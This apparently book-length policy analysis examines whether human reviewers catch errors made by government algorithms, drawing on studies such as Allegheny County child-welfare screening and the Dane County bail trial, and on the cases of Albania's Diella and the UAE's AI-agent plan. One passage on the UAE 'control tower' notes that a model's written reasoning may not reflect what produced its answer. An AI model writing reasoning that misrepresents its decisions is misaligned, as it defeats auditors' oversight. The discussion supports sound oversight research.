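These results are weaker evidence about officials than they first appear. The participants were laypeople, and the typical participant in the first experiment spent 12 minutes on the whole task, or less than half a minute per defendant. More importantly, participants saw only the five facts that the model had used, plus the defendant's race and gender, so they had almost no other information to help them catch the model's mistakes.

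The task also required reviewers to forecast whether a defendant would miss court, so they could reason well and still be wrong. Many errors in benefits administration, however, involve facts that someone can look up. An Australian officer with a claimant's payslips could have found out what she earned in a given fortnight. The experiments provide little evidence of how often an officer would catch that kind of error.

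### Selective deference in the Netherlands

In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who study public administration, tested whether people trust an algorithm more than a human adviser. In the first, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and told the rest that a human expert had. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

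The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

Selective adherence could make a biased system worse. Suppose software wrongly flags 100 Dutch and 100 foreign applicants for fraud, and a reviewer clears half of the Dutch group but only a quarter of the foreign one. The review has created a gap, because 50 Dutch and 75 foreign applicants still face an investigation. If the software had already flagged more foreigners, as the Dutch childcare model did, the review would have widened the gap.

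The third experiment tested civil servants. The researchers again found no automation bias, and this time they found no selective adherence either. They suggested that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal. But civil servants also differ from the general public in training and experience, which may explain the result instead.

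These experiments compare trust in an algorithm with trust in a human expert, so a finding of "no automation bias" doesn't rule out overreliance, because people could trust both too much. A claimant who loses her benefit because an official followed an algorithm's bad advice is still harmed, even if the official would have followed a human's bad advice just as readily.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

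The best evidence that officials can resist a faulty machine comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and screeners decide which reports it should investigate. Since August 2016, a program has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or receive another report. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the program labels the investigation "mandatory", and a screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

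The county later discovered that a fault had fed the program wrong data, often zeros in place of other values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied 11,802 reports in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

Screeners investigated 66% of all cases the program labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They rejected the other 43% of the mistaken labels, even though they had to ask a supervisor each time.

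The screeners did better when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the others. Cases that should have had a mandatory investigation were about as likely to be investigated whatever score the screener saw, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. In the 11–15 range, social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the screeners had good reason to worry.

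Screeners were much less likely to correct a score that was too high, except among the very highest scores. This may be because they fear missing an abused child more than they fear an unnecessary visit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of human errors in Maryland sentencing recommendations, which found that judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations but followed mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. Reviewers in different jobs thus catch different mistakes. In a welfare office that punishes overpayments, reviewers may learn to look for errors in the claimant's favour and let others pass.

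The study is limited because it was retrospective and uncontrolled, and because most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the correct ones. "Wrong" also means only that a score differed from the recalculated one, so a screener who investigated a family with a wrong score may still have heard something alarming on the phone.

The screeners also may not have noticed the fault. They heard the call, could look up the family's records in a separate database, and had learned to do the job before the program existed, so they could decide sensibly while giving the score little weight. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the screeners might have discovered the fault if the program had displayed the data behind each score. They compensated for it case by case while the program went on producing wrong scores. Individual review can therefore protect many people without leading anyone to repair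 the system, which is why Citron wanted someone to investigate the systems themselves.

De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the program started would do as well, which matters for the argument about losing staff. They could not test this because their data end in December 2017, only 16 months after the program started.

### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, tested a risk score in a real court. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to free someone on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal record to estimate whether he will miss court, commit a crime or commit a violent one. A further formula turns these estimates into a recommendation. Court staff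 calculated both for everyone but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even, which made the two groups of cases comparable.

The first year of the trial produced 1,891 cases for analysis. The judge accepted a signed promise in 705 of 943 cases (74.8%) without the score and 705 of 948 (74.4%) with it. Imai and colleagues also saw tentative signs that the score made decisions milder for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

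Similar totals could hide better individual decisions, so Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) checked in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* whether the judge had made fewer mistakes. They counted it as a mistake to demand cash from someone who would have caused no trouble, or to accept a promise from someone who then caused trouble. The first kind of mistake is hard to count because nobody knows how the person would have behaved if the judge had accepted a promise instead.

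Random assignment gets around this problem by letting researchers work out the difference in mistakes between two groups, even though they cannot count the mistakes in either. Suppose two similar groups of 100 people each include *h* people who would cause no trouble after a signed promise, where *h* is unknown. In the group without the score, the judge accepts a promise from 55 of these *h* people and demands cash unnecessarily from the remaining *h* − 55. In the group with the score, he accepts a promise from 58 of them and demands cash unnecessarily from *h* − 58. The score therefore reduces the number of unnecessary cash demands by three, whatever *h* is.

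In the real trial, the judge agreed with the program's recommendation in 69.9% of cases without seeing it and in 75.5% when shown it, but the score did not significantly reduce mistakes. Following the program every time would have been worse, because it recommended cash bail too often for people who would have caused no trouble. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that a large language model would also have done worse than the judge, though the paper dates from 2024 and newer models might do better.

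The judge often overruled the program, rejecting its advice in 162 of the 335 cases (48%) where it recommended cash bail and the judge could see the recommendation. The judge did not have to follow the score, had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's work and family.

The trial may also have kept the judge in practice, because half of the cases came without a score and the judge had to decide those unaided. Staff who see a recommendation in every case get no such practice. The result is based on preliminary data from one county.

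A judge who overrules a program may also be pursuing a different aim. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, point out that many government decisions have to balance risk against other goals, so better predictions do not necessarily lead to better decisions. They note that in Kentucky, a risk score recommended release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only to 35% before it fell again. Some judges may have misjudged the risk, while others may have thought even a small risk was too much. Seeing a risk score may make a judge think more about danger and less about the defendant's liberty.

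### Assistants that give direct answers

Unlike a risk score, which leaves the official to write the decision, a language model can supply the whole answer, with reasons. In tests that Nicolas Spatola reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors.

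If this holds in government offices, a short pilot could overstate how well human review works. Staff new to an assistant might catch most of its mistakes in the first month, and the agency might conclude that human review works. A year later, the same staff could be approving drafts they would once have rejected. The agency might not notice, because its usual performance measures, such as cases closed per day, would have improved.

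Spatola's article, a summary for a general audience, gives no sample sizes or figures, so it is hard to say how large the effect is or whether it applies to trained officials. The effect does fit Niu's account of the Ming emperors and their secretaries' drafts. In another of Spatola's experiments, human advice influenced people more than algorithmic advice did. This is consistent with the Dutch finding that people do not trust a machine merely because it is a machine.

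### The arithmetic of reviewing a million decisions

Reviewers who catch some mistakes can still miss many. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and gets 5% of them wrong. If reviewers catch 30% of the mistakes, 35,000 people would still suffer from mistakes that a human had approved. The Allegheny screeners rejected 43% of mistaken labels, and at that rate the number would be 28,500.

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Of the 1,000 decisions in the example, 950 were right. If the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of these, she adds 19 new mistakes to the 35 she missed. That makes 54, more than the 50 the system made alone. A reviewer who catches 30% of the mistakes reduces the total only if she wrongly overturns fewer than 15 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 1.6%. This is why it matters that the people in Green and Chen's first experiment mostly did worse than the model. An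 agency that counts only how often its staff override the software cannot tell whether they are helping.

Lack of time makes the problem worse. A reviewer who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, without breaks. That may be enough to check that a name and a date match, but not to read a file and phone an employer. At that pace, reviewing a million decisions a year would take about 23 people working 220 days each. At 20 minutes per case, it would take about 189. An agency that bought the software to save on staff will be reluctant to hire 166 more reviewers.

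An agency could use careful readers more efficiently by giving them a random sample of files. Reading 1,000 files for 20 minutes each takes one person about 42 working days. If the readers recognise most errors when they have enough time, they will find nearly 50 mistakes and can look for a common cause. Correcting a fault in the program could then help thousands of people whose files nobody opened. But a sample does not replace appeals, because it will probably miss a mistake that affects only a few people.

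### Conditions that improve review

Independent information seems to matter most in catching errors. The Allegheny screeners and the Dane County judge had sources other than the program, while the online participants had almost none. The groups also differed in training and in what was at stake, so the comparison cannot prove that the information made the difference. But it is hard to see how a reviewer could catch an error in a calculation without outside information. A reviewer of Robodebt debts who saw only the tax office's yearly income figure and the program's result could have confirmed that the division was correct, but not that the person had earned the income evenly over the year.

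Time is nearly as important as independent sources, because reviewers need it to consult them. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on software. They list having time to inspect the records among the likely reasons the screeners succeeded.

Reviewers also need authority to disagree. The Allegheny screeners show that a moderate hurdle, such as having to ask a supervisor, does not stop people from overruling the machine. But authority alone does not make their decisions better. Judges have always had that authority, yet the score did not make the judge in Dane County more accurate.

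There is least evidence about penalties, because none of these experiments varied what happened to people who overruled the machine. Spatola argues that in offices with productivity targets, staff stop questioning a system when the drawbacks for them seem to outweigh the benefits. This is plausible and fits Niu's point about blame. But removing all consequences would probably be a mistake, since De-Arteaga and colleagues report that people show less automation bias when they have to answer for their decisions. An agency could ask reviewers for a brief reason whether they accept or reject the output, so that agreeing is not easier than disagreeing.

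Explanations from the software help less reliably. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found they reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to check. A ten-page explanation of a housing decision would not meet the first condition if the official could decide the case herself from three pages of documents.

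An agency can test whether its reviewers catch errors by slipping files altered to contain known mistakes into their work. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a day sees 4,000 in 20 working days. If the agency adds 40 altered files and she spots 12, she has caught 30% of them. Repeating the test a year later would show whether she has become less watchful, as Spatola's results suggest she might. Adding unaltered files that experts have already checked would show how often she overturns correct decisions.

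Green would require evidence of this kind before an agency may use an algorithm. The agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing, show that its planned form of human oversight works, publish the justification and get democratic approval for it. The check would then come before the contract, as Santoro thinks it should. A trial before launch would still not show how long reliance on the system affects reviewers, so the agency would have to keep testing them for as long as it used the system.

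## Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that his new cabinet would include a program called Diella. It would take charge of public tenders, in which companies compete for government contracts, and make them "100 per cent free of corruption", as Brussels Signal (2025) reported. A year later the system for tenders was still in development, and Albania's Constitutional Court has since found that nobody had appointed Diella to the cabinet.

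### From chatbot to cabinet

Diella, whose name means "sun", began in January 2025 as an assistant on e-Albania, the portal through which Albanians apply for about 95% of public services. The assistant answers questions and helps people obtain official documents. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. By September it had handled 972,000 interactions, and about 36,000 documents carried its digital seal, according to a government web page reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*.

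Two presidential decrees made Rama responsible for setting up and running "the virtual minister of Artificial Intelligence, 'Diella'", according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja*. Decree 331 of 12 September 2025 appointed Rama as prime minister, and decree 333 of 15 September appointed his ministers. Diella was not among the 16 people whom the president approved as the cabinet, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out. The decrees therefore gave the program no legal status or powers.

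### No part in real tenders so far

Rama said the power to choose tender winners would move away from the ministries step by step. A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had any real part in decisions, and the government had not disclosed what data the system used or who supervised it.

In May 2026 the policy researcher Alba Brojka concluded in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* that Diella would probably never handle public tenders. She reports that AKSHI was expected to buy a different AI system for that work and had not answered her questions. She describes the announcement about Diella as political communication bordering on public relations.

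That September, Albania's procurement chief told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development and that officials had only just drafted its specifications (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*). On this evidence, Diella has not assessed or decided any actual tender.

Rama's claims have also become more modest. The government's web page says Diella's mission is to make services more accessible, digitise documents and bring AI into important sectors, and does not mention tenders. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that at the United Nations in September 2026, Rama presented Diella as a tool for more accessible services and a more accountable state.

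Amendments to Albanian law in 2024 let AI help officials draft requests for bids, run electronic auctions, monitor contracts, and suspend or resume a tender when a company complains. Brojka's summary does not include choosing the winner of an ordinary tender among these uses. She criticises the amendments for not saying who is liable when the software goes wrong.

### Can a program be a minister?

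Article 100 of Albania's constitution requires every cabinet member to be a natural person, according to DW. A practical reason for such a rule is that parliament can hold a person accountable. It can ask a minister why her ministry paid too much for a road, and force her out if she lied about it. A program can generate an answer, but dismissing it is no penalty, and its operator could start an identical copy the next day.

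Rama replied that he would answer for Diella himself. According to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*, when he presented his government to parliament on 18 September 2025, he said the decree made Diella part of his responsibilities, so its message would take part of his speaking time. Screens then showed a video in which the avatar said, "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition members banged on their desks and walked out.

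This reply largely answers the constitutional objection, but it weakens the promise about corruption. If Rama is to answer for a bad award, he must be able to correct the system that made it. The same power would let him, or somebody acting for him, change a sound award. Diella was supposed to keep politicians away from tenders, but it can't do that completely while a politician is accountable for its decisions.

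### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party challenged the decrees. They argued that the president had created a ministerial post by decree, when only parliament may create one, according to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025). The court rejected their request by a majority on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

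The majority never decided whether the decrees were constitutional. It held that the disputed passages addressed only the prime minister and laid down no general rule of the kind that members of parliament can ask the court to review. The 39 members also could not bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the president had infringed. The court regarded Diella as a program that has no legal personality and cannot act independently, so the constitutional rules on who may become a minister did not apply.

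Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the case, because a minister has to be a person who bears political and legal responsibility. They considered that presenting a program as a minister conflicted with the laws on how the government is organised and was not just a matter of image.

A third judge agreed with the result but thought the first reason was enough. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* reports his concern that the majority had ruled on matters nobody had raised. If someone brings those matters to the court later, it may treat them as already settled.

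The court dismissed the case but set out principles that would matter if the government followed them. Using AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official who legally holds a power remains responsible for what the software does and cannot use the technology as an excuse. The court also called for a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against bias, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have manipulated its data.

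Under these principles, Rama could not move the choice of winners from the ministries to Diella just by announcing it. A ministry that followed the software's advice would still have made the award itself. But it is uncertain how firmly the principles bind anyone, because the court stated them in a case it declined to decide on the merits.

The judgment also describes Diella as a tool for processing data in tenders, although the procurement chief had said three weeks earlier that the project was still in development. The judges had considered the case on documents alone, so they may have mistaken what the system was meant to do for what it was doing.

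A company that lost a tender because of the software would probably have an easier case than the members of parliament, since it could show that it was harmed itself. It would first need to know that the software had affected the decision, and Brojka finds nothing in Albania's procurement law about how officials should monitor such a system.

### The actor who lent Diella her face

A program without legal personality cannot be sued, so anyone it harms has to sue the people and organisations behind it. The Albanian actor Anila Bisha has done this over the avatar, which uses her face and voice.

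Bisha had agreed to lend her likeness to the assistant on e-Albania under a contract that ended on 31 December 2025. She says she never agreed to portray a minister, and that the government kept using her image after the contract expired. She is suing the cabinet, the prime minister, AKSHI and a private company that worked on the project, according to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*. She is claiming €1 million and says people harass her online and call her Diella in the street.

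A government spokeswoman called the lawsuit absurd but said the government welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court. By early March 2026, an administrative court in Tirana had refused to order Diella's immediate suspension but allowed the case to go ahead, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). A law professor quoted in the article says Albanian data protection law treats a person's face and voice as personal data, and that using them beyond the agreed time or purpose is a violation.

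The dispute shows how easily a government can give a system a new purpose, though it has little to do with whether a program can govern. Bisha agreed to the use of her face for a help desk, and within months the government was using it to promote a minister. The same can happen to people's records. An agency that collects data to issue birth certificates may later use it to look for fraud, as Dutch agencies did when they linked their databases.

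### Why the idea appeals

Albania has good reason to want less corruption in public tenders. Brojka notes that the country ranks 91st of 182 in Transparency International's corruption index and that prosecutors have brought corruption cases against 30 former senior officials. Albania also has to reduce corruption to join the European Union, which Rama has promised it will do by 2030. He told the New York Times that technology has no friends and does not fear reprisals, whereas Albania is a country of cousins where impartial dealings are difficult. Sætra makes much the same point in his defence of rule by AI.

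Many people elsewhere in Europe also like the idea of handing political decisions to software. In the 2019 *European Tech Insights* survey by Spain's IE University, 25% of the Europeans polled were somewhat or totally in favour of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. In the 2021 survey, 51% were in favour of replacing some national members of parliament with an AI that would have access to people's data. Support reached 66% in Spain, while 69% of respondents in Britain were against.

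The two polls, neither of which covered Albania, used different questions, so their figures do not show that support doubled in two years. The 2021 question also combined two proposals, and someone who only wanted fewer politicians could have said yes without trusting AI. Neither question specified who would build the system, what goals it would have or whether voters could remove it. People were therefore comparing politicians they knew with an imaginary machine, which they could picture as honest and competent.

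### The investigation of AKSHI

Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors suspect the leaders of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group. They put the agency's director and deputy director under house arrest. 24 Ore's *OCCRP*, a summary of an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, says that the alleged bribes included wine boxes full of cash and that the authorities have ordered more than €40 million in assets seized. No court had convicted any of the suspects when the investigation appeared in August 2026.

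The allegations include kidnapping as well as bribery. In August 2025, a month before Rama's announcement, men in a car with a police siren abducted Gerond Meçe, who runs a technology company. He said they put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints about more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. Prosecutors suspect the group that profited from the tenders of organising the kidnapping.

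Diella's development was reportedly not among the suspect tenders, so the case gives no reason to think that anyone corruptly bought or altered the chatbot. But if Brojka is right that AKSHI will buy the new system, an agency under investigation for rigging tenders will run the tender for software meant to prevent rigging.

### Who would choose the winners

Nobody can bribe a program, but someone has to decide how it compares bids. Suppose company A offers to build a clinic for €900,000 and scores 5 out of 10 for experience, while company B asks €1 million and scores 9. The software gives A full marks for price because its bid is the lowest, and B gets nine-tenths of full marks because A's price is nine-tenths of B's.

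| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Price counts for 60 points, experience for 40 | 60 + 20 = 80 | 54 + 36 = 90 |
| Price counts for 90 points, experience for 10 | 90 + 5 = 95 | 81 + 9 = 90 |

B wins under the first set of weights and A under the second. The software applies both correctly, so an official who wants A to win only has to choose the weights. Bidders would notice this if the weights had to be published in advance. They would find it much harder to detect a change in how a model converts a company's documents into a score of 5 or 9.

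Past corruption could also enter the system without anyone intending it. Brojka warns that a model trained on old tenders may learn to favor the companies that won them by bribery. She recommends removing suspect tenders from the training data, but officials can remove only those they know about.

The complaints system has a similar weakness. Suppose the software suspends a tender when a company complains and resumes it when the company withdraws its complaint. If somebody forces the owner to withdraw at gunpoint, the software will follow its rules and resume the tender, but an experienced official might wonder why a company had suddenly dropped a dozen complaints.

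A well-designed system might make it harder for officials to rig tenders by recording every change and applying the same criteria to all bidders, but only if somebody outside AKSHI can inspect the settings and records. The agency falls directly under the prime minister's office, according to *How to Spend €10 Million on Cookies and Chocolate*, published by The Albanian Mechanism, a blog critical of the government. If so, moving decisions on awards from the ministries to a system that AKSHI runs would bring those decisions closer to the prime minister.

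Rama also plans, by the end of 2026, to give 83 members of parliament their own AI assistants to brief them on sessions they missed and suggest replies in debates, according to McCarthy Tétrault. If the government configures these assistants too, it will influence the information given to the members who are supposed to question it.

Diella's title attracted attention around the world but gave the program no authority. The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half of its government on AI agents suggests that governments can delegate far more without such a title. In Albania, the authority would lie with whoever writes the specifications, chooses the training data and can change the settings. So far, human prosecutors have uncovered the alleged corruption at AKSHI, and they could do so because they did not depend on AKSHI to identify suspicious tenders.

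## The United Arab Emirates' plan to run half of its government on AI agents

In April 2026 the leaders of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced that AI agents would take over half of the federal government's work within two years. But by the end of November, the agents in use mostly helped staff, and the Cabinet had adopted a strategy whose wording allows much less autonomy.

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates whose hereditary rulers choose the president. The Federal National Council, a partly elected assembly, mainly advises. No legislature can block a large project, so the government can start one quickly, but people also have fewer ways to stop it if it goes wrong.

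### The announcement of April 2026

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, presented the plan at a Cabinet meeting on 23 April. It would move 50% of government sectors and services to agentic AI for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to *Under directives of UAE President and in world first* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM. Sheikh Mohammed wrote on X that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time", according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*.

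Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, oversees the plan, and the minister of cabinet affairs, Mohammad Al Gergawi, chairs the task force that carries it out. In May the Cabinet told each minister to head a team that would convert at least half of the ministry's services and operations to AI agents. The teams set their own targets and indicators, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves roles, responsibilities framework* (2026).

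Sheikh Mohammed said he would measure performance across government by "speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI". Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, and Emilija Stojmenova Duh, a former Slovenian minister for digital transformation, attack this standard in their 2026 commentary, calling speed of adoption "a vendor's metric", but they leave out that he also mentioned quality. Even so, speed is easier to measure than quality, especially when each ministry chooses its own indicators. An Emirati minister who abandoned a system after live tests went badly, as Amsterdam's officials did with their fraud model, could look slow.

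### From a slogan to a platform

In August more than 100 federal officials attended a workshop on using AI in policy and strategy. Its guiding principle was "human leads, AI enables", according to WAM's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). The officials also discussed frameworks for classifying tasks, which could define the principle in practice by setting which tasks stay with people.

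On 25 November the Cabinet approved a strategy for agentic AI and a shared platform called FedAI, on which federal agencies will build and run their agents. The strategy's targets are to train all 80,000 federal employees, halve the time government operations take, and keep at least 90% of the AI systems inside secure government infrastructure, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026).

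Some of the targets are hard to interpret. The strategy is supposed to improve the quality and accuracy of the government's output by 90%, but an agency that already gets 95% of its decisions right cannot get 90% more of them right. It could instead cut its errors by 90%, from 50 per thousand decisions to 5. For that, it would need to know how many errors it makes now, and WAM gives no starting figure.

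Two days later the government announced the first 17 partners for the platform. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) describes FedAI as a way for agencies to share tools and reduce development costs. The partners include Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, IBM, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi company G42, according to WAM's Arabic announcement. Having several suppliers could let the UAE avoid the trouble the Pentagon had when it relied on a single AI vendor, if agencies can move an agent from one supplier's model to another's. But a fault in the shared platform can affect many ministries at once.

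### What the 50% counts

In WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026), the task force's chairman gives two targets. The first is to move half of government services to agentic AI, and the second is to move half of internal operations, such as finance, human resources, procurement and audit. An agent that matches invoices with orders would help meet the second target without making any decisions about residents.

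Even for services, the percentage depends on whether the government counts services or applications. Suppose a ministry offers ten services. One handles 910,000 applications a year and the other nine handle 10,000 each, for a total of one million. Converting five of the small services would cover 50% of the services but only 5% of the applications. Converting only the large one would cover 10% of the services and 91% of the applications.

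The degree of autonomy matters even more. In April the government promised autonomous decision-making, but the November strategy refers to models "supported by" agentic AI. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) describes FedAI as managing processes with little human intervention, while The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) describes the same strategy as one for "assistive AI". "Assistive AI" is close to the government's Arabic term, which literally means "assistant artificial intelligence". The difference may only be one of translation, but it lets the government count a service toward the planned half even if an agent drafts a letter and an official decides.

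Mohamed Roushdy, the chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, says in Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the government could reach its 50% target if it counted AI-assisted services, especially simple ones that many people use. He expects problems of trust and accountability to hold back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas.

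The 50% target also covers only the federal government, which issues passports and residence permits. The individual emirates provide many everyday services. The National's *Mira is a milestone* (2026), a comment article by a former head of the digital agency Smart Dubai, notes that Dubai's app brings together more than 380 services and Abu Dhabi's more than 1,200.

### Can humans lead if AI decides?

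Sheikh Mohammed said that AI "decides", while officials say that humans lead. Both can be true if people set the goals and rules and agents decide individual cases. But an official who only sets the rules may never see the mistakes that hurt particular people. If "humans lead" means that an official approves each case, then the official makes the decision rather than the agent.

The plan's figures suggest that officials will have little time to approve cases. Al Gergawi wants 80,000 trained employees to have the productive capacity of 800,000. If each official's output rises tenfold, they will have a tenth of the time for each piece of work. A file that once got 20 minutes would get two, about as long as the overloaded reviewer who handles 200 cases a day has for each one.

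Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, gave more detail on the limits in October. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, while the risk from a mistake was too high in the other 30%. The 50% target is therefore below the share officials thought tolerable. Al Olama compared the permissions for agents to those in a bank, where one employee prepares a large payment and another must approve it.

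He also said that it was "a red line" if an agent's decision would affect someone's livelihood. This could be the plan's most important safeguard, but it is hard to apply to whole services. Al Olama mentioned some document renewals as low-risk. Approving a work permit renewal is harmless, but refusing one can lead to a foreign worker losing his job. The government could let agents approve applications and leave every refusal to an official. Delays would need a similar rule, because leaving an application undecided can do as much damage as refusing it.

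### What is in operation now

The government launched its first four agents on 20 May, and WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) describes what they do:

- The procurement agent supports purchasing teams and streamlines their procedures.
- The tax agent helps to verify data and review tax files.
- The customer service agent finds information for staff who answer the public.
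- The technical agent manages IT services and helps staff to fix faults.

The technical agent seems to have the most independence. The tax agent could affect people the most, since its findings may influence which businesses the authority pursues, but it is not described as issuing tax demands. The Ministry of Cabinet Affairs also had about 140 AI assistants in May. As described, the agents mainly advise officials or do internal work, and none refuses permits or benefits by itself.

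The public will first deal with an agent through Mira, a government assistant that the UAE unveiled in November. A resident will be able to tell Mira in ordinary language that she wants to renew a document, and Mira will find the right service, fill in the application and follow it up. The first services will open in March 2027, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid witnesses launch of new UAE Government services model* (2026). Ministers demonstrated services including those for passports, work permits and family residence permits. Khaleej Times' *UAE to launch AI assistant Mira for government services in March 2027* (2026) reports that officials expect Mira to cover all government services before the end of 2027.

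Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) explains that Mira will not pay a fee without the user's approval and that decisions remain with the user. These limits protect users from applications they did not want to make, but do not let them know whether a person or another agent will decide on an application after Mira submits it.

### AI that helps to write the law

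The UAE had already decided to use AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 the Cabinet created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to help draft new laws and revise old ones. *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that the office would link federal and local laws with court judgments and data on public services, so that AI could track the effects of laws and regularly suggest amendments. The government expected the AI to speed up lawmaking by 70%. Marina De Vos, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, warned in the article that an AI might propose rules that make sense to a machine but not in human society.

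In September 2026 the Cabinet added an advisory system for ministers. Its 32 specialised assistants analyse policies and legislation, compare them with foreign practice and earlier Cabinet decisions, and recommend what to do, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026). The system will also monitor how officials carry out the decisions.

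In both projects, people still approve the laws. But the assistants draft for ministers much as secretaries drafted replies for the Ming emperors, and ministers who want faster decisions have good reason to accept the drafts. If AI also applied the resulting rules, a mistake in a draft could affect residents before any official had examined it closely. The September system follows what happens after a decision, so it could conceivably help find such mistakes, but only if it looked for harm to individuals as well as delays.

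### Supporters and critics

The supporters' strongest points are speed and consistency. Karan Gupta, a consultant at EY-Parthenon, said in Khaleej Times' *Agentic AI to run 50% of UAE govt services* (2026) that agents could work around the clock, apply a policy the same way to everyone and check data across departments. Someone who wants a trade licence or a visa could finish the process in one session. Sid Bhatia of the software company Dataiku expects waiting times to fall from days to minutes, and others expect agents to start a renewal before the resident remembers it is due.

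These benefits are plausible for simple applications. A person who needs a permit to start work loses pay each day she waits, and uniform treatment leaves less room for favouritism. But most of the experts in the article work for companies that sell such software or advise on it, and they made their predictions a day after the announcement. The UAE also has less to gain than a country that still uses paper forms. Satisfaction with its priority services had already reached 92%, by the government's own figures.

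Ramos and Stojmenova Duh call the plan "reckless". They argue that an agent's mistake can harm thousands of people before anyone notices, whereas a caseworker's mistake harms one. Government bodies in the UAE completed more than 308 million digital transactions in a year, according to The National. If agents handled half of them and got one in a thousand wrong, they would make about 154,000 mistakes a year. Many of these would be trivial, such as a badly timed appointment, but a few might cause people to lose their homes or jobs.

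Their second objection is opacity. Each agent's decision depends on the one before, so by the time harm is visible, nobody may be able to trace its cause. One agent might misread a date, a second might conclude from it that a permit had expired, and a third might block a payment. The commentary appeared in April, before Al Olama described a "control tower" to which every federal agent must connect. The tower records each agent's actions and reasoning, and people and AI systems audit the records. Good records would let an auditor trace the error back to the date, but they would be less useful for explaining why the first agent misread it, because the reasoning a model writes down may not be what produced its answer.

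Ramos and Stojmenova Duh also argue that automated systems make people prove their innocence when the state should have to justify its action. They imagine a migrant worker who loses his right to stay because the software cannot read his employer's filings. Two policies that the Cabinet approved in April add to this concern. One makes digital records the official source of core data, and the other has agencies collect data once and then share it. A wrong entry could therefore spread from one agency to the next. But a single correction could also fix it everywhere, if the person affected can find out which entry is wrong and who can change it.

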